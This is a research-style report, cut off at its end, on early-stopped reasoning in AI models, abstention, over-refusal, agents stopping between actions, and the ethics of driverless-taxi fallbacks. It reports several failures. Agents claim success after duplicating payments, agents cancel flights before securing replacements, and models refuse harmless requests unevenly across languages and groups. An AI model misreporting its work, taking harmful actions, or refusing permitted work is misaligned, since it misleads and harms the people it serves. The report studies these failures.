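A language model that has to stop reasoning early usually answers anyway, and the reader may not know that its reasoning was incomplete, whereas a car that hands over control signals that it can't continue. Many models also answer when they have plenty of time but too little information. An agent that can make payments or cancel bookings may leave a task half done if it stops early.

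### What stops the reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call these reasoning models, and call the text before the answer "thinking". A special marker ends the thinking and starts the answer. Several things can stop a model before it produces that marker itself:

- A token limit. If the limit covers only the thinking, the model still gets to answer. If it covers everything the model writes, the text may break off with no answer at all.
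- A time limit. The software running the model stops waiting after a set number of seconds. Time limits also apply to single actions, such as a request to a payment service.
- A forced early answer. The software inserts the marker while the model is still thinking, either at a fixed point or when some test suggests that the model is ready.
- A spending cap. Providers usually charge by the token, so this works much like a token limit. But one cap may cover many tasks, and an agent can then run out because of what another agent spent.

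Many providers also let customers choose a lower "reasoning effort". The model then tends to think less on its own, and nothing interrupts it.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model thinks. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker at a set limit. To lengthen it, they suppressed the marker whenever the model tried to stop and added the word "Wait". Lengthening the thinking raised their model's score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, but it doesn't help every model. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tried it on models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy fell steadily as their thinking grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000.

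Budget forcing makes the model behave like an anytime algorithm by forcing it to answer early. Unlike Emam and Gerdts's planner, it doesn't check the unfinished result, so the user gets the answer even if the model hadn't finished working it out.

### How much accuracy is lost

Early exit stops a model's reasoning only when more thinking seems unnecessary. The method in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) detects words such as "Wait", where a model often changes direction. It gets a trial answer at that point and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in the answer is high. In tests of 11 models on 10 benchmarks, this shortened the reasoning by 19% to 80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5%.

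A later audit by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, was less favourable. They compared ten methods on five small open models, recording each model's full thinking once and replaying the same text to every method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no thinking, with Yang and colleagues' early exit, and with full thinking.

| Model | Maths and science: none | Early exit | Full | Factual questions: none | Early exit | Full |
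|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 52.4 | 46.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 74.0 | 82.1 | 58.7 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | 71.5 | 74.9 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 54.0 |

In maths and science, early exit reduced accuracy for all five models by 2 to 12 percentage points, while removing thinking altogether reduced it by 29 to 45 points. On factual questions, thinking helped much less, and both Qwen models did worse with early exit than with no thinking. Part of the difference from the original results may come from the choice of models and from Nguyen and colleagues' use of each method's default settings.

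Longer thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues stopped the models at random points and generated eight answers at each. Answers from later stops were better on average, but right answers turned wrong about 1.2 percentage points more often, on average, than random variation would explain.

Inserting the marker doesn't always end the reasoning. After an early stop, Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning inside nearly half of its answers, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. The test for this relied partly on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which can also appear in a finished answer. Correct answers also came with weaker supporting reasoning, which makes them harder to check. Another model scored how well the remaining reasoning justified each answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, every early-exit method in this comparison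 lowered the scores of correct answers by at least 9.8 points.

Commercial models can also do much worse with less thinking. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. At medium effort instead of the usual setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 58.9% of 341 tasks to 33.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 52.5% to 39.9%. The scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 fell only slightly. But their lower setting was "high", and each company defines its settings differently, so these results don't show that Anthropic's models are less affected by reduced thinking.

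Comparing long and short thinking without controlling for the question can be misleading. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that answers were least accurate when thinking reached the token limit, partly because hard questions lead to long thinking. The same problem affects evidence on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer thinking on science questions was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and calibration showed no simple pattern. That comparison doesn't show how a model's confidence changes when someone cuts its thinking short on a given question, which is what a user would need to know.

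Developers can also train a model to work within a limit. According to *Budget Internalization* (2026), models trained with a fixed limit became more accurate near that limit but gained little from a larger one. A model trained to answer quickly may therefore be unable to think for longer on a hard case.

Most early-exit methods only let the model answer or keep reasoning. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also lets it stop early and pass the question to a fallback if the question looks unsolvable within the full budget. This saves tokens and avoids a forced guess, but someone still has to provide the fallback.

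### Does less thinking make a model less safe?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether models with little time to think comply with dangerous requests that they would otherwise refuse. They used four open models, 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they generated eight chains of thinking, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and produced eight answers from every cut.

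Whether the model refused or complied rarely changed after the first fifth of its thinking. At the 20% cut, disagreement among the eight answers was already below 0.2, on a measure that would be 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. Ri and colleagues could often predict the outcome even earlier, from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking.

Switching thinking on or off had a larger effect, changing the usual response to as many as 30% of prompts in some tests. But no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b refused both more often.

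*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for models that screen prompts and answers for harm. Training them on long reasoning gave no significant benefit over training them on one-sentence reasoning. These results suggest that a moderate cut in thinking affects safety less than it affects mathematics. However, they come from open models well behind the best commercial ones, and they concern single replies, whereas an agent also has to notice risks that appear only after it has started work.

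### Questions that more thinking can't answer

A model can also lack information that it can't work out by thinking longer. Suppose a dog owner says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so the model should ask for it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential facts or have an unclear purpose. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to detect models that abstain too much. Any reply that avoids a definite answer, including a request for more detail, counts as abstention. Another language model judged the replies and, in a check, agreed with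 human judgements 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining from answering. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, even in maths and science, their strongest subjects.

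Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's thinking at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. A higher limit made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The thinking often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. This may be because reasoning training mostly rewards correct answers to answerable questions and rarely rewards declining to answer.

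Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured both how often models noticed that a question lacked information and how often they abstained from answering it. Before further training, the models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Training on these questions raised the rate for one Qwen3 model from 21.1% to 63.6%, but its thinking identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it sometimes recognised the problem and still answered. Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide first whether a question was answerable, and to stop at once if it wasn't. After that, models that noticed missing information almost always abstained.

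*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares 83 people with open reasoning models. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on unanswerable ones. The models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their thinking, so much of the rest served no purpose. The researchers retrained four small models with a reward for stopping at that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the thinking became 44% shorter.

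Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, at least among those that researchers could compare directly, but adding unanswerable questions to the training can reverse much of this effect. How the newest commercial models behave is less clear, because that added training used small open models. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) offers a little evidence on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. On 18 scientific tasks, the agent could reply that the data were insufficient. It gave that reply in only 59% of runs after the researchers had removed data it needed, and never when the data were intact.

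Some models instead abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Abstaining does prevent errors. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave acceptable answers equally often (38.8%), but Llama abstained more and made things up in 30% of cases, compared with 59% for Gemma. Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how bad an invented answer is compared with no answer, as in Chow's rule. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, penalises a wrong guess more than an abstention.

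*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so it leaves out the uncertainty that arises when an answer exists but is too hard for the model to find in the time available. "I don't know" would be an honest response in that case, but the benchmark would count it as a mistake.

### Refusal and its costs

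Refusing can hurt the person who needed help and may not get it elsewhere, even if it looks safe to a developer because the model has done nothing. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats excessive caution as a real problem alongside the risk of harm. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also discourages needless refusals. In 2025 OpenAI described a training method called safe completions, which rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, rather than teaching it to comply or refuse according to how suspicious a request looks. That answer may be a partial one or general advice.

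When models do refuse, they seldom soften the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of refusals were explicit and only about 3% began with an explanation. A user who gets a clear refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, though the refusal doesn't help them find another source.

Refusal rates also vary with the language of the prompt and the group it names. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about different groups of people. The model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that named a Black person. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. But when the task was to remove the hate from hateful text, models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in English, according to *Analyzing Bias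 in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026).

A user's stated identity can also affect whether a model refuses. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users who wrote in a dialect associated with it. Models were more likely to refuse users who said they were Black, but the difference fell to 0.6 percentage points when the prompt was in African American Vernacular English instead. For prompts in Singlish, the English of Singapore, refusals fell below the baseline.

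The researchers think dialect may make models worse at recognising sensitive topics, so fewer refusals are not necessarily an advantage. If they are right, the same model may refuse harmless requests from people who state their identity and answer dangerous ones from people who write in dialect. Counting refusals doesn't separate these two errors, so a fair comparison would need the rates of wrong refusal and wrong compliance for each group.

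### When an agent stops between two steps

An agent that abstains halfway through a task may already have done damage. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in one way, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

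The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Being better at completing tasks did little to make a model better at abstaining. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that they couldn't book the replacement, and only then reported a problem, which would have stranded the traveller, as in the invented example at the start of this report.

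A payment shows what a safe place to stop requires. Suppose an agent has to move £100 between accounts at two banks:

1. It takes £100 from the first account.
2. It adds £100 to the second.

If the agent reaches its token limit after step 1, the money is in neither account. If another agent then restarts the task, it takes a second £100.

Three techniques help:

- A checkpoint is a saved record of progress. If it shows that step 1 has finished, the next agent can go straight to step 2.
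- A rollback returns everything to its earlier state. Where that isn't possible, a compensating action offsets the first one, such as paying the £100 back.
- An idempotent step has the same effect whether the agent performs it once or several times. The agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to its request. The bank acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the original result.

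A checkpoint alone isn't enough. The agent might stop after the bank has taken the money but before recording the withdrawal, so the record would show step 1 as unfinished. If the request has an idempotency key, the next agent can send it again without withdrawing the money twice. The £100 is still missing until someone finishes or reverses the transfer, so the system also needs a way to restart unfinished work.

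*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes making an agent's changes final only if the whole task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses the changes or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) keeps changes provisional until the agent finishes. In 15 trials with files, it undid a failed agent's changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds. Changes to files on the system's own computer are much easier to undo than a payment at someone else's bank.

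### Why checking before a retry isn't enough

An agent often doesn't know whether an action went through. If a payment request times out, the bank may never have received it, may have carried it out and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing and email. The table shows how often the strongest models duplicated an action when told to do everything exactly once.

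| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still working on it when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents looked up the account, saw the payment and stopped. In the second, the payment wasn't visible yet, so they sent it again and both payments went through.

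Li proves that when the delay has no known maximum, no amount of checking can rule out both duplicate and missed payments. The agent can't tell a lost request from a slow one until the slow one arrives. If it eventually retries lost requests, it will also retry any request delayed for longer than it waits, risking a duplicate payment. Never retrying avoids duplicates but leaves lost payments unmade.

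Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays varied widely, even waiting an hour in each run prevented fewer duplicates than idempotency keys did. Letting agents attach a key to every action that changed something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because agents nearly always used keys when they could. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry.

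The people affected may not find out promptly, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

The key's reliability depends on what it contains and how long the system stores it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system computes the key from selected details of the request and stores it for 24 hours by default. This lets the system catch a repeated request when the agent no longer has the first one in its context, the text it can currently draw on. But if the key contained only the payee and the amount, the system would treat two genuine £100 payments to the same payee on the same day as one. A retry after 24 hours could also charge the customer again.

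### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can't unsend an email, and an airline may have sold a cancelled seat to someone else. Compensation may also not undo all the harm. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice and might have missed another payment before the refund.

For such actions, the order of the steps matters more than the ability to reverse them. The travel agent in Liu and colleagues' example should check that a suitable seat is available before it cancels anything. Even then, someone else could take the seat between the check and the purchase. If the agent buys the new ticket before cancelling the old one and then runs out of tokens, the traveller has two tickets instead of none, which may cost money but still lets them fly.

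## Does a fallback remove harm or move it to someone else?

A travel agent program that holds two seats to protect its user keeps one of them from another customer. Many fallbacks likewise help one person but leave another worse off. To decide whether a fallback is worth having, a designer needs to know how much harm it prevents, how much it causes and who bears it.

### A ledger of harm

A harm ledger lists everyone a fallback might affect and gives the expected harm to each, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. It then gives the same figures for a comparison, meaning whatever would have happened without the fallback. The comparison could be

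- the unfinished plan the agent had when its time ran out
- the action it would have chosen with enough time
- what a competent human would have done.

Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives each person's gain or loss. If the fallback changes anything, there are four possible results.

| Result | Total harm | Is anyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | Falls | No |
| Total reduced, but some harm moved | Falls | Yes |
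| Harm merely transferred | Stays the same | Yes |
| Total increased | Rises | Yes |

Suppose a driverless taxi's planner reaches its deadline on a narrow street. Its unfinished plan is to squeeze past a cyclist. There is traffic behind the taxi, and an ambulance further back is on its way to a patient. With another second of computing, the planner would have found a way to pull over. A careful human driver would have slowed down and stopped half on the pavement. The figures are invented units of expected harm.

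| Party | Carry on with the unfinished plan | Stop in the lane | Pull over after further computation | Careful human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Following traffic | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambulance patient | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Stopping in the lane cuts the total harm from 10 units to 6, but 5 of those 6 fall on people who would have borne none if the taxi had carried on. If there were no traffic or ambulance behind the taxi, the passengers would bear 1 unit and everyone else none, so stopping would remove harm without moving any to someone else.

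### The same stop under three comparisons

The result for the lane stop depends on what it is compared with.

| Lane stop compared with | Passengers | Cyclist | Following traffic | Patient | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on | −5 | −4 | +3 | +2 | −4 | Total reduced, but some harm moved |
| Careful human driver | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | 0 | Harm merely transferred |
| Pulling over | −1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | Total increased |

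The taxi's maker and a critic could truthfully claim, respectively, that the stop reduced harm by 40% and that it increased harm by half, because they would be comparing it with different alternatives. Carrying on is the right comparison for deciding what the taxi should do once its time has run out, because it doesn't yet have a plan for pulling over. Pulling over is the right comparison for deciding whether a faster planner is worth the money. A regulator deciding whether to allow such taxis on the road should compare the stop with what the human driver would have done.

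The choice of comparison can also influence people's judgement. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, people chose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under the same plan. A company that describes its fallback only by the crashes it avoids will probably get more approval than one that also describes the delays.

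To add up the figures in a ledger, a designer has to decide how many broken wrists are as bad as one late ambulance, and reasonable people will disagree. The figure for a group also may not show how the harm is divided among its members, since 3 units for following traffic could mean a serious risk to one motorcyclist or a slight risk to each of ten drivers.

### Is a fallback only an omission?

The taxi's maker might object that it doesn't need a ledger, because a taxi that stops isn't doing anything to anybody. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

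1. A fallback is an omission, because the agent declines to act on its unfinished plan.
2. Someone who omits to act only allows harm and doesn't do it.
3. Allowing harm needs no justification.
4. A fallback is therefore morally neutral, whoever suffers from it.

A classifier that gives no answer is plausibly just omitting to act, but a taxi has to brake to stop. Even after it has stopped, it can do harm by staying still. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined someone who suffocates another person by sitting motionless on their chest. By his test, an agent's part in a harm is positive, which is roughly what people mean by doing harm, if most of the things the agent could have done would not have led to it. Most of the things the taxi could have done would have left the lane clear for the ambulance, so by this test it harms the patient by blocking the way.

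The second premise treats every omission as merely allowing harm. Philippa Foot, who helped start the modern debate, gave the example of an actor who doesn't turn up for a performance. The actor has done nothing, but has spoiled the performance rather than allowed someone else to spoil it.

Philosophers also disagree about people who remove a protection, such as an enemy who pulls away a safety net while someone is falling towards it. Blocking an ambulance is similar, because the patient would otherwise have had help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views that give different answers here:

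- Samuel Rickless counts removing a protection as allowing harm.
- Jeff McMahan counts it as allowing harm only if the agent provided the protection in the first place and certain other conditions hold. The taxi company didn't provide the ambulance, so it would be doing harm.
- Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category. It is normally no worse than allowing harm, but it is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. The ambulance doesn't belong to the taxi company.

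McMahan's and Hanser's views therefore make blocking an ambulance harder to justify than failing to provide one.

The premise that allowing harm needs no justification is the weakest. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who finds his cousin drowning and watches him die. Most people struggle to see a moral difference. Warren Quinn, among others, defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm. He held that doing harm needs a stronger justification, although the two can be equally bad when unjustified. But even on Quinn's view, allowing harm needs a reason, and parents who don't feed their children can't excuse themselves by saying they did nothing.

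A machine also has a weaker claim than a person to be left alone. Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, argues that people need some freedom to allow harm because their bodies and belongings would not really be their own if others could always demand the use of them. A driverless car doesn't own its body, and programming it to act takes no more effort in principle than programming it to stay still. It may therefore be reasonable to require an empty taxi to do things for other people's safety that would be too much to ask of a human driver. The requirement would have to be weaker with passengers on board, because any risk to the taxi is also a risk to them. Woollard adds that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to driverless cars depends partly on conventions that society has yet to settle.

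The whole argument is also only about the moment when the taxi stops. The taxi's engineers chose the default action long before that. They had time to think and could expect the default to be used on many streets, so even a default of doing nothing is a deliberate policy.

Philosophers have discussed a related case in which someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning and then doesn't warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Staying silent seems worse than failing to save a stranger, though it isn't a second act of poisoning. Most people's intuition is that the poisoner must warn the victim even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. The taxi's engineers meant to reduce harm, so they are much less blameworthy than the poisoner. But they set up what happens later, so they can't treat the delayed ambulance as a misfortune they merely failed to prevent.

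The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives some support to stopping. In one of Woollard's examples, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay. Woollard concludes that it must stop anyway, because driving over the pedestrian would be doing harm. For the same reason, a taxi shouldn't hit a cyclist to save time. However, the passenger in her example was relying on the car that stops, whereas the patient in the ledger was relying on an ambulance that had nothing to do with the taxi.

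### Omission bias

Omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action, may help explain why the argument from omission is appealing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 children, but most people set their limit well below 9.

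In later experiments, reported in *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that people always judged an action more harshly than an omission when both led to the worse of two outcomes. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination research shows either an "omission" or a "bias".

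A designer with this tendency might prefer stopping in the lane to pulling over, even though stopping causes more harm in total. Pulling over creates a small risk to the cyclist, and if the taxi hits the cyclist, its steering will clearly have caused the injury. The harm from stopping looks less like something the taxi did.

The vaccination experiments don't prove that such a designer would be making a mistake. In those experiments, the same child faced both risks, so choosing the greater risk of death was hard to defend. A fallback usually moves risk from one person to another, and a designer could object to a manoeuvre because it is unfair to the cyclist.

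### Principles for judging a shift

The ledger isn't enough to decide whether a fallback that makes someone worse off is acceptable. People have proposed several principles for deciding this, but the principles lead to different conclusions about the taxi.

Under the principle of **least total harm**, the taxi should pull over, which has a total harm of 4. If it can only carry on or stop in the lane, it should stop. In conventional risk analysis, a risk is similarly acceptable if the total benefits are greater than the total risks.

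The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that minimising total harm lets a benefit to one person justify a harm to another. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines a gas leak in a factory. The managers can either send in the only person able to repair it, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas, so minimising total harm means sending him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to impose such a high risk on one individual.

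The best argument for minimising expected harm is that it reduces actual harm over many similar decisions. That argument applies to everyday planner timeouts, which a large fleet may have thousands of times. It is less persuasive for a rare event, such as an earthquake that stops the whole fleet at once, because too few of these happen for the results to average out.

One version of **priority to the worst-off** is to minimise the largest burden on any party. That burden is 6 if the taxi carries on, 3 if it stops in the lane and 2 if it pulls over, so the ranking is the same as for total harm.

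Another version, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, who probably include the ambulance patient. If the patient's harm counts w times as much as anyone else's, the lane stop scores 4 + 2w and carrying on still scores 10. Carrying on is therefore better than the lane stop when w is greater than 3. Pulling over remains best because it doesn't harm the patient.

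In *Toward a Responsibility‑Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (KTH, 2018), Per Wikman-Svahn and Lars Lindblom defend a theory of this kind that also considers responsibility. On this view, an injury to a driver who was following too closely would presumably count for less than the same injury to someone who had kept a proper distance.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks when something else can override it. A strict answer is that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless that person gains more than they lose. This would rule out all three options for the taxi, because each endangers people who don't benefit from its journey. Carrying on endangers the cyclist, stopping in the lane endangers the traffic behind and the patient, and pulling over endangers the cyclist and the traffic behind. Hansson rejects the strict rule because it would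 also end car traffic.

Requiring everyone's consent would have a similar effect, since each resident could veto everyone else's driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. A driver may expose others to the risk of a breakdown because those others expose the driver to the same risk. People may also exchange different risks, for example when one person lives near a factory whose products another person uses. His final rule permits a risk only if it belongs to a social system that benefits the person exposed and gives them a fair share of the advantages.

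Under this final rule, adding up the total harms and benefits isn't enough to judge the lane stop. The patient would have to benefit from driverless taxis as a whole, for example because they reduce her risk of being in a crash by more than they increase her risk of waiting for an ambulance. She would also have to receive a fair share of the gains.

**Protection for uninvolved people.** The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published 20 rules for automated vehicles. Under the ninth rule, "parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The rules are non-binding recommendations, according to Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published*.

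The rule doesn't specify who is involved. The passengers and the drivers behind presumably are, because they are using motor vehicles, while the patient presumably isn't. The cyclist could be either. If the cyclist is involved and any added risk counts as a sacrifice, the taxi may carry on or pull over but may not stop in the lane. If the cyclist is uninvolved, none of the three options is allowed.

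| Principle | Carry on or stop in the lane? | With pulling over also available |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
| Smallest burden on the worst-affected party | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
| Patient's harm counts more than three times as much | Carry on | Pull over |
| No risk without a greater benefit to the person exposed | Neither | None |
| Hansson's final rule | Depends on the whole system | Depends on the whole system |
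| German rule, with only the patient uninvolved | Carry on | Carry on or pull over |
| German rule, with patient and cyclist uninvolved | Neither | None |

It would be strange to let the taxi expose its passengers and a cyclist to 10 units of risk to spare a patient 2. The German rule is more plausible if "sacrifice" means something worse than adding a small risk, such as steering into a bystander to save the passengers. On that reading, the rule would allow the lane stop but offer little guidance on ordinary delays.

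The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving requires a vehicle in an emergency to reach a "safe condition" without human help, and calls for a common definition of that condition. A definition based only on the passengers' safety would conflict with the commission's concern for uninvolved people.

Most of the disagreement is about what the taxi should do once it runs out of time. Every principle that gives a definite choice among the three options permits pulling over. A designer can therefore avoid much of the dispute by ensuring the taxi rarely has to choose between carrying on and stopping in the lane. The commission similarly asks manufacturers to prevent critical situations from arising.

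### Why companies can gain by moving harm

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can have several of these roles. The taxi's passengers are exposed but also benefit. The company benefits and decides, but its managers aren't physically at risk. The patient is exposed without benefiting from the ride or having any say in the decision.

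This gives the company a reason to prefer harms that nobody can trace to it. A crash with a cyclist has an identifiable victim, who can sue, and regulators usually require a report. An ambulance delay may have no identifiable victim, because a patient who dies after waiting longer might have died anyway.

Hansson illustrates the difference with three invented chemicals. Each causes five extra cancers among 1,000 exposed people:

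- The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify all five victims.
- The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from about 10 to 15. Researchers can detect the increase but can't tell which patients are the extra ones.
- The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from about 100 to 105, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The harm is equally great in each case, but only the first chemical's victims can prove that it injured them. Hansson notes that societies often spend much more to save identified people than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can identify. Crashes resemble the first chemical, while deaths from occasional ambulance delays are more like the third.

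Suppose the taxi company has to pay for all the harm to its passengers and the cyclist, but only a third of the harm to following traffic, because courts usually blame the driver behind. It pays nothing for the harm to the patient.

| Option | Total harm | Harm the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 10 |
| Stop in the lane | 6 | 2 |
| Pull over | 4 | 3.3 |

Stopping in the lane is best for the company, although pulling over causes a third less harm. Stopping in the lane would also save the company the cost of a faster planner. Engineers can produce this outcome without wanting to harm a patient, just by improving the numbers the company measures, which are more likely to include crashes than other people's waiting time.

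Publicity can have the opposite effect, as it did after the San Francisco blackout. But a single two-minute obstruction rarely gets publicity, even if thousands of them add up to a serious loss.

The same incentive exists outside driving. A lender's records show unpaid loans but may not show what applicants lost by waiting. A language model's dangerous answer is more likely to make the news than a needless refusal.

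### When moving harm can be fair

The strongest defence of the lane stop is that it can be fair even though it moves harm. All traffic rules burden somebody, and a predictable fallback that lowers total risk can still be fair to the people it leaves worse off on a particular day. That fairness could come from spreading the burdens, from reciprocity or from compensation.

If everyone is equally likely to be a passenger, a cyclist, a following driver or a patient, the lane stop lowers each person's expected harm from 2.5 units to 1.5. Until they know which role they will have, they all have a reason to prefer it to carrying on. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving uses similar reasoning to defend programming that minimises the number of victims, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest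 beforehand even though it will harm a few people.

The defence is weaker for someone who never takes a driverless taxi. If that person is equally likely to have any of the other three roles, stopping in the lane raises their expected harm from about 1.3 units to 1.7. They could still be better off overall if the taxis prevent enough crashes to outweigh that increase.

Reciprocity is most convincing for the drivers behind, who also expect others to put up with their emergency stops and breakdowns. A predictable fallback lets them prepare by leaving more space. The argument is harder to apply to a patient who has no car, or to residents of a street where the taxis stall especially often.

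Compensation could cover some of the remaining unfairness. Compared with carrying on, the lane stop reduces the harm to the passengers and the cyclist by 9 units and increases the harm to the others by 5, so those who benefit could in principle compensate those who lose. But money can't make up for a death, and a company can't pay a patient whom nobody can identify, though it could pay the ambulance service instead. Hansson holds that a justified risk overrides a person's right without cancelling it, so an operator may still owe something to the people behind its taxi even when stopping was the right choice.

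The defence also depends on the stop being hard to avoid. Hansson imagines a society in which one class of workers takes almost all the dangerous jobs. These workers are slightly better off than they would be outside the society, but the arrangement is still unjust because the other class gets most of the advantages. Stopping in the lane would be unfair for a similar reason if the company could have afforded a planner fast enough to pull over, because the following drivers and the patient would bear 4 extra units of harm to save the company money.

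## How can a fallback be designed so that less harm is moved?

A faster planner would need its fallback less often, but every agent sometimes has to act before it has an acceptable decision. The number of people this leaves worse off depends on what the agent can do besides stopping, where it stops, how early it begins the fallback, and how many other agents stop at the same time.

### Several fallbacks in order

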